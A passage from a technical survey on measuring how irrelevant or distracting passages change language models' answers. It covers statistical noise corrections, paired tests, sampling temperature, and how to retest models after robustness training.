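This is 50% for a question the model gets right half the time, and 18% for one it gets right nine times in ten.

Chance alone could produce the numbers in the invented example. Suppose the model always gets 62 of the 100 questions right, always gets 2 wrong, and gets the other 36 right half the time. It will average 80 right answers. If the tester runs the test twice with no passage either time, about 9 right answers will become wrong and about 9 wrong ones will become right. That is a flip rate of about 18% and a degradation rate of about 11%.

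A tester therefore needs to know how often answers flip when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check that compares two samples of answers from the same model. Fasolino's comparison of identical prompts served the same purpose.

Two runs of each condition are enough for a rough estimate. The tester counts the flips between a run without passages and a run with them, and then subtracts the average of the flips within each condition:

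excess flips = flips between conditions − (flips without passages + flips with passages) / 2

If a question has probability p of a right answer without the passages and p′ with them, the expected difference is (p − p′)². Averaged across all the questions, the difference estimates the mean squared change in the probability of a right answer, and its expected value is zero if the passages have no effect. If the flip rate is 18% between the conditions, 14% between the two runs without passages and 16% between the two runs with them, the difference is 18 minus the average of 14 and 16, or 3 percentage points. That could mean that 3% of the questions switched between always right and always wrong, or that 12% became 50 points more or less likely to get a right answer.

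### Instability and worst-tail degradation

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues estimated these probabilities by running each question many times. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA and HLE. They made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from their invented words, which are random strings of letters. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, so both conditions had 20 trials per question.

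For question i, let s be the probability of a right answer. The change caused by the added text is the average over the M texts minus the probability without any text:

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₘ) / M − sᵢ₀

Zhang and colleagues summarize these changes in two ways. Instability is the average size of the change, whichever direction it goes. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

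instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / N

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the worst-affected 10%)

Suppose a test has four questions, with changes of −60, +50, +10 and 0 points. The average change is zero, but instability is (60 + 50 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 30 points. If the tail were the worst quarter of questions instead of the worst tenth, worst-tail degradation would be 60 points.

Both measures are above zero even when the added text does nothing. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 trials will differ by an average of 12.5 points. Taking absolute values prevents these differences from canceling out, and picking the worst tenth selects the questions on which the model was unlucky. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise as follows:

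1. They take each question's 20 results without added text.
2. From those results alone, they draw a fake baseline and ten fake groups "with text". Any difference between them is due to chance.
3. They calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from the fake groups.
4. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the results to get a noise floor.
5. They subtract the noise floor from the measured value.

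For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points. Subtracting the noise floor of 10.6 leaves 10.0, so about half of the apparent damage was noise. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, noise made up a much smaller share, and subtracting it lowered the figure from 65.3 to 53.2.

The table shows the corrected results for these two models, neither of which used reasoning. Average change, instability and worst-tail degradation are in percentage points.

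| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | HLE | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
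| Mistral-Large-3 | HLE | 5.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | SimpleQA | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, but its worst-tail degradation reached 12.2. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3 points of accuracy on GPQA, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 53 points on the worst 19 of the 190 questions.

Gains on other questions offset much of the damage. GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the second-placed team in a Champions League group without the random strings, but named Napoli with them. Another question asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw that costs $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered $23 without the strings and correctly answered $13 with them. The meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points. That model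 also had the highest instability of any model, at 13.6, so high instability doesn't necessarily mean that the text lowered accuracy overall.

To check the noise correction, Zhang and colleagues used half of the trials to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the damage. A question that looked bad in the first half only by chance will usually do better in the second. This method gave a higher figure than subtracting the noise floor in 31 of 32 cases, including 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, so the figures in the table are probably a little low.

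On a hard benchmark, a model with few right answers can't lose many, a floor effect also seen in the rewording tests. Mistral-Large-3's worst-tail degradation on HLE was only 12.2 points, but it started with an accuracy of 5.1%, or about 25 right answers out of 500. Even if it lost all of them and they were all among the 50 worst-affected questions, the result could not exceed 51 points. Models are easier to compare when they start from similar scores. GPT-5.4 started at 11.5% on HLE and had a worst-tail degradation of 18.8 points, while GPT-5.5 started at 12.9% and had one of 4.3 points.

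Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more stable answers either. Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on the original MMLU with instruction training and 58.5% without it, but its worst-tail degradation was also larger with the training (40.7 points against 24.5). Part of that gap in degradation may be another floor effect, but Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern (21.3 points against 13.7) even though its two versions were almost equally accurate.

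The main drawback of these measures is the amount of text the model has to process. Running 20 trials on each of 500 questions, with 10,000 tokens of added text per trial, takes 100 million tokens of input for one model on one benchmark.

### Measures for real search results

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with ordinary search results. They gave eleven models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages each. They took the passages from two search systems and presented them in the original order, in reverse and shuffled. They used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether each answer was correct.

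They defined three measures:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them.
- Size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer with a given number of passages is at least as good as the answers with every smaller number.
- Order robustness depends on how much the score for a question varies when the same passages appear in different orders.

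The formula for order robustness uses the standard deviation σ of the scores across the orders, and averages the result over all questions and numbers of passages:

order robustness = average of (1 − 2σ)

When a question is tested in three orders and each answer is marked right or wrong, it scores 1 if all three results agree and about 0.06 if one differs. The measure is therefore close to the share of questions for which order makes no difference. A question that the model gets wrong in every order also scores 1.

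All eleven models had no-degradation rates above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini were above 90%. This is good evidence that ordinary search results leave most answers no worse. But the no-degradation rate looks more favorable than the degradation rate because it includes questions the model already got wrong, which can't get worse. In the invented example, 10 of 100 answers become worse, so the no-degradation rate is 90% even though the model loses 12.5% of its right answers.

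This also helps explain why some larger models had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones. A model that answers more questions correctly at the start has more right answers to lose. Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large lost its right answer on about 14% of the questions. If a model started with 60 right answers out of 100, losing 14 would give a degradation rate of 23%.

Cao and colleagues also estimated that Mistral-Large and o3-mini would each gain about 12 points if passages never made an answer worse. Some of that gain could be luck, because the estimate takes the better of two answers to each question. In the coin-flip example above, taking the better of two runs without passages would raise the score from 80 to about 89.

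The same caution applies to the order of the passages. Average accuracy was similar in all three orders, but was much higher when the best order was picked for each question. Cao and colleagues conclude that each question has its own best order. To confirm that, a tester would need to repeat the runs and check that the same order is best for each question again.

### Paired tests and confidence intervals

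An injection test gives two results for every question, so the tester should compare them in pairs. The sign test is the simplest way to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the questions that flipped, 18 in the invented example. If passages helped as often as they hurt, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Eighteen coin tosses split 10 to 8 or more unevenly about 81% of the time, so these results are no evidence that the passages lowered accuracy.

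A confidence interval also shows how large the drop might be. With b losses, c gains and N questions, the standard error of the net change is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

In the example, the standard error is √(18 − 4/100) / 100, or 4.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 6.3. If the tester treated the two runs as tests on separate questions, the standard error would be 5.8 points.

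Detecting a small drop takes many questions. With a flip rate of 18%, a test needs about 3,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 2 points. Finding no significant change on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Even a very large test might show no net change in a model whose answers flip often, because the sign test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains.

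Repeating each question can reduce the number of questions needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently from run to run, and data noise comes from the benchmark using one of many equally good sets of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance.

Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows how much the scores of two typical models must differ to be significant at the 5% level.

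| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points |
| Paired | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over repeated runs | 2 to 4 points |

The same reasoning applies to comparing one model with and without passages. Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated runs often helps a lot. But averaging removes only prediction noise, so it can't replace a broad set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended both pairing and averaging, but gave no data on how much averaging helps.

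Testers also have to avoid counting related results as independent. If they put ten different passages above each of 100 questions, they get 1,000 results, but a model that is unsure about one question may fail with several of its passages. Treating all 1,000 results as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

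The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. The program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten results for each question it draws. It recalculates the score and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Zhang and colleagues calculated their intervals this way.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the approximation behind it holds only for large samples. The problem is worse for the degradation rate, which uses only the questions the model first got right. For 10 losses out of 80, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 6.9% to 21.5%. If several questions share a document, Wilson and other simple intervals are also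 too narrow, because they treat every question as independent.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before turning the logits into probabilities, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so many testers set the temperature to zero to get repeatable results.

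Setting the temperature to zero makes chance flips rarer, but it also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and a passage lowers the right answer's probability from 95% to 55%, with the rest going to one wrong answer. The model still answers correctly, so the test shows no effect. If another passage lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the answer flips, although the probability has barely changed.

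Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee stable behavior either. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) studied RAG systems that decide whether to search. On SQuAD questions, that decision flipped often at all four temperatures tested, from 0 to 1. Wang calls lowering the temperature or fixing the random seed brittle, because it works only while the model stays exactly the same. Unlike averaging over several runs, lowering the temperature can also change the model's average score.

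Higher sampling temperatures can increase the damage from bad passages. *TempPerturb-Eval* (Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab, 2025) tested five models on 600 HotpotQA questions, running each condition three times. The gold passages were altered by replacing sentences with irrelevant ones, deleting sentences or masking names. GPT models' scores began to fall at a temperature of 1.4 and Llama models' at 0.6, while DeepSeek's reasoning model stayed nearly constant. For GPT-4o, all three alterations did more harm as the temperature rose.

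These scores measure how similar an answer is to a reference text, not whether it is correct. At a temperature of 2.0, some answers were garbled text in several languages, which lowers similarity whatever the passage contains. The experiment also damaged gold passages instead of adding distracting ones. It is good evidence that temperature can change the result of a robustness test, but it doesn't show how much the results of an injection test would change. Testers should use the temperature that the finished product will use and run each question several times.

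### Whether models fail on the same questions

Two of the studies seem to disagree about whether different models have the same weaknesses. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage, not the model. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between which questions meaningless text affected in one model and which it affected in another. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00.

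Noisy measurements can't explain the zero correlation between models. Zhang and colleagues split each model's trials in half at random and found that the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so each model has its own fairly consistent set of affected questions. They calculate that even a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

The two findings are compatible because the added texts were very different. Amiraz and colleagues compared meaningful passages, some of which contain a tempting wrong answer. Any model that can read the passage about *One Piece* on Cartoon Network will find the date 2007 in it. Random strings contain no answer, so their effect probably depends on details of each model's training. Even between two versions of Gemma, before and after instruction training, the changes had a correlation of only 0.01.

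The studies also measured different outcomes. The distracting effect depends on whether a model abstains, not on whether its answer is right. The same passage might distract two models equally but change different answers from right to wrong, because the models had learned different facts. Neither study tested whether meaningful distractors change the results on the same questions across models.

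Different kinds of irrelevant text affect some of the same questions within a single model. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random strings, random tokens, web pages and unrelated questions with answers. On MMLU-Pro, the per-question effects of two kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37. The effects also depend on length, since the correlation between those of 10 and 10,000 tokens of random strings was only 0.08.

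Testers can therefore reuse a set of distracting passages across models, though it's better to check a sample on each model first, because some passages distract small models much more than large ones. But for each new model, testers have to find out again which questions it gets wrong when filler is added, using filler of the length and kind that the product will handle.

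## Retesting a model after an attempted fix

A developer whose model does badly on an injection test can train it on examples with distracting passages and then run the test again. A higher score may mean that the model has become more robust, but the model may have only learned to recognize the kind of distractor in the test, or stopped using passages altogether. To tell these apart, the developer needs to retest with new kinds of distractor, kept out of training, and with questions that the model can answer only with a useful passage.

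| What the model learned | Original kind of distractor | New kinds of distractor | Questions that need a useful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| To resist distraction | Better | Better | No worse |
| The test's style | Better | Little change | No worse |
| To ignore passages | Better | Better | Worse |

Questions about invented facts work well for the last column. The tester runs every set and the closed-book condition both before and after the fix. Training can change how many answers a model recalls, which changes its score with passages even if the model is no more robust. Fixes that involve no training, such as blocking attention heads or telling the model to check which question each passage answers, need the same retest.

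### Learning the test's style

In a 2017 study, Jia and Liang tried retraining as a fix. They trained one copy of BiDAF, a reading system, on ordinary SQuAD questions and another on the same questions plus versions with distracting sentences. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Original kind of distractor | 34.8 | 70.4 |
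| Changed distractor | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The changed distractor came at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and it used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". These small changes removed most of the improvement. Jia and Liang suggest that the system had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, found that the distractor's position mattered more than the fake answer in it. A stronger system trained with the distractor always at the end scored 79.5 when the test also put it at the end, and 52.0 when the test put it at the start. When training used random positions but a fixed list of fake answers, testing with a different list lowered the score by only about 4 points. Varying both in training produced scores of 76 to 77 on all four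 versions of the test and lowered the score on clean questions by about one point.

Varied training therefore removes these two shortcuts. But all four versions used sentences written by nearly the same method, and the varied training covered every position. A stricter retest would also change how the passages are made, for example by training on generated passages and testing on real records from the wrong year.

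### Learning to ignore passages

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can teach a model to neglect retrieved passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, explains that this happens when the model already knows the answers to many of the examples. It can answer these from memory, so training strengthens recall instead of use of the passage. The proposed remedy is to add examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory and the passage's answer is marked correct. Too many of these could make the model more likely to accept false passages.

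*HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical benchmark, measures the two faults separately. One measure, like the degradation rate, covers right answers lost to an incorrect passage. The other covers questions the model gets wrong without a passage:

over-reliance on parametric knowledge = questions still wrong with a correct passage / questions wrong without a passage

Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong closed-book and still misses 8 of them (20%) when given correct passages. If it misses 20 of the 40 (50%) after a fix, the fix has made it worse at using passages. A model that ignored every passage would still miss nearly all 40, but its degradation rate would be near zero.

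The rate from before the fix matters because some models use passages poorly to begin with. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that small models often failed to answer even when given a gold passage. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters also lost answers they already knew, and this happened about as often with gold passages as with ordinary search results.

### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

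Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages and the right answer. One training set used the top search results, and another used the top results after reranking. In the third, called "hard", half the prompts had a gold passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages and no gold passage. The right answer was still the target when the gold passage was missing, so training on those prompts rewarded the model for answering from memory.

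The team tested the models on other questions, with passages prepared in the same three ways. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test passages | Gold passage present | No fine-tuning | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | No | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| All three kinds | Yes | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| Reranked results | No | 4.1% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
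| Reranked results | Yes | 63.6% | 68.9% | 61.2% |
| Hard | No | 16.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% |
| Hard | Yes | 47.9% | 55.7% | 57.6% |

Compared with training on reranked results, hard training raised accuracy by 12.1 points when there was no gold passage and lowered it by 3.4 points when there was one. Overall accuracy rose from 47.0% to 49.4%. But when the test passages were reranked search results, which are closer to what a product would use, overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 50.8%.

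Training on hard passages has the higher overall score partly because of the mix of test passages. Amiraz and colleagues describe a balanced mixture, but their published scores are consistent with each other only if hard passages make up about half of the test. If the three kinds of passages counted equally, the overall scores would be 50.1% for training on hard passages and 49.5% for training on reranked results.

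Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the search finds a gold passage. If g is the share of prompts with one:

overall accuracy = g × accuracy with gold + (1 − g) × accuracy without gold

With reranked results, hard training raises accuracy by 4.5 points on prompts without a gold passage and lowers it by 7.7 points on prompts with one. It raises overall accuracy only if g, the share of prompts with a gold passage, is below 4.5 / (4.5 + 7.7), or 37%, assuming accuracy on each type of prompt stays the same as g changes. In the test, about 78% of these prompts had a gold passage.

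The experiment also can't show that the harder distractors caused the gain. Half of the hard training prompts had no gold passage, compared with perhaps a fifth in the other two sets, if those resembled the test prompts. More practice at answering without evidence could explain much of the difference.

The improvement carried over to new questions. On TriviaQA, hard training raised accuracy without a gold passage from 58.4% to 68.9%, while accuracy with one barely changed, from 87.5% to 87.0%. On PopQA, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 21.6% without a gold passage and fell from 75.1% to 71.2% with one. The model still did far better with a gold passage than without one, so it had not learned to ignore passages altogether.

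However, the test passages came from the same methods as the training passages, so the retest didn't cover new kinds of distractor. Amiraz and colleagues also don't report closed-book scores after training, which would show whether the model had simply become better at recalling facts. Their accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they can't rule out that the training made the model guess more often.

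### Rewarding the model for finding useful material

Lee and colleagues built a training dataset called NoisyInstruct and used it to compare several fixes. Its questions, on subjects such as mathematics, code and science, appear alone, with a hint, with a distractor, or with both. The hint gives useful background but not the answer.

The team tried four main approaches:

- Prompting adds instructions for finding and using relevant material in a long context.
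- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the right answer and the useful material.
- Reinforcement learning on outcomes lets the model try to answer and rewards it when a judge model accepts the result.
- The Rationale-Aware Reward adds a second reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful material in a marked part of its response.

The team abbreviates the last method to RARE, but the method is unrelated to Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The table gives arithmetic means, calculated from the published scores, over NoisyBench's eleven datasets with distracting text.

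| Model | No fix | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered both Qwen models' scores substantially. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new examples. The outcome reward produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, and the rationale reward added about 2 to 3 points for each model. Three methods that automatically refine the prompt or store notes for later questions helped little.

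The published percentages again use harmonic means, which make some gains look larger. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain is 306% by the harmonic mean and 58% by the arithmetic mean. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper lists an average of 55.5 after training with both rewards, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is about 44.7, a gain of 25%.

The gains were also uneven across tasks. About half of the 8-billion-parameter model's total gain came from the three alignment datasets. On all three RAG datasets, it did better with the outcome reward alone than with both rewards (34.3 versus 30.3 on MuSiQue, for example).

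The Qwen results need extra caution because their starting scores don't match the paper's main results. On the 2025 AIME with distracting text, Qwen3-4B scores 59.3 without training in the main results but starts at 14.4 in the training experiment. Even after training with both rewards, it reaches only 25.5. The 8-billion-parameter model's starting scores do match.

NoisyInstruct and NoisyBench use the same three kinds of distractor, and the team generated both sets by the same procedure. They found little similarity in meaning between the two sets, but passages on different subjects can still share a style. The three RAG datasets are a partial exception because their distractors came with the original datasets. All three models improved on all three datasets with either reward, by 2 to 22 points. This is the best evidence here that the training works on distractors from another source.

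A reward for finding useful material should discourage a model from ignoring its passages. Lee and colleagues also report higher scores on clean prompts after training, so the fix did not cause a general loss of ability. But they don't compare the same questions with and without a useful passage, so it is unclear whether the models became better at using such passages.

### Training on documents without the answer

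Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a fault that the developers had introduced through their training data. They had added artificial examples with long documents and questions about them. This raised scores on long-context benchmarks but also made the model rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

The experiment measuring the fault used factual questions and related retrieved documents that did not contain the answers. Each test question also came with four example questions, written so that they could be answered from those documents. In one condition, the model saw the four examples with their answers and then the test question. In the other, it saw the same examples with their supporting documents, and the test question with documents that lacked its answer.

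The documents lowered scores by 30% to 40% relative to scores without them. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%. If the model scored 60% without documents both before and after training, its score with them would have risen from between 36% and 42% to 54%. Yandex doesn't publish the actual scores for this test, so readers can't check whether the score without documents also changed.

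Part of the original drop may also come from the examples, whose documents always contained the answer. That pattern could reasonably lead the model to answer the test question from its documents too. The training may have taught it when to depart from the pattern, which is useful but different from resisting distraction in general. The design also has no control with neutral filler, so the drop includes any effect of the longer prompt.

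The model improved greatly on one kind of distractor, but Yandex reports no tests with new kinds. Yandex also doesn't compare how well the model used helpful documents before and after the fix, so we can't tell whether the model became worse at using them. The released model had not learned to ignore documents altogether, since it scored 74.1% on questions that require finding figures among many financial documents.

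### Keeping the benefit of good passages

A fix can also fail on passages that are only partly useful. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticizes earlier training methods for treating these passages like completely irrelevant ones. A model should use the relevant part of a partly useful passage, but may need to abstain when the passage is completely irrelevant. The questions that need a useful passage should therefore include some where the answer is one sentence in a mostly irrelevant text.

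*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests both sides of this trade-off more directly. In its training method, the model answers each question with and without passages, and the rewards for using the passage and for keeping the answer from memory are compared. The tests cover correct, false, self-contradictory, irrelevant and partly relevant passages. With false passages, one model's accuracy rose from 8.1% with ordinary prompting to 37.3% with this method, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy when the passages were fully accurate.

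Before training, the model scored 25.8% on the same test without any passages. A model that perfectly resisted false passages would normally only return to its closed-book score, so the training probably also improved the model's ability to answer from memory. A closed-book retest after training would show how much of the gain came from that improvement.

Training on distractors doesn't have to teach a model to ignore its prompt if the prompt always contains information needed for the answer. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the model has to read the prompt to find the quantities, and training on the hardest distractors gave the strongest robustness, including on kinds of problem outside the training set. A developer can do the same in RAG by putting a gold passage with an invented fact among the distractors, so that the model can't answer from memory and has to select the right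 passage.

Stronger models may gain less from such training. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) found that the benefit of elaborate robustness training shrinks as models become more capable. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two rewards together added 15.7 points for the model with the lowest starting score and 2.4 for the one with the highest. When the gain is that small, it could be canceled out if the model becomes even slightly worse at using good passages.
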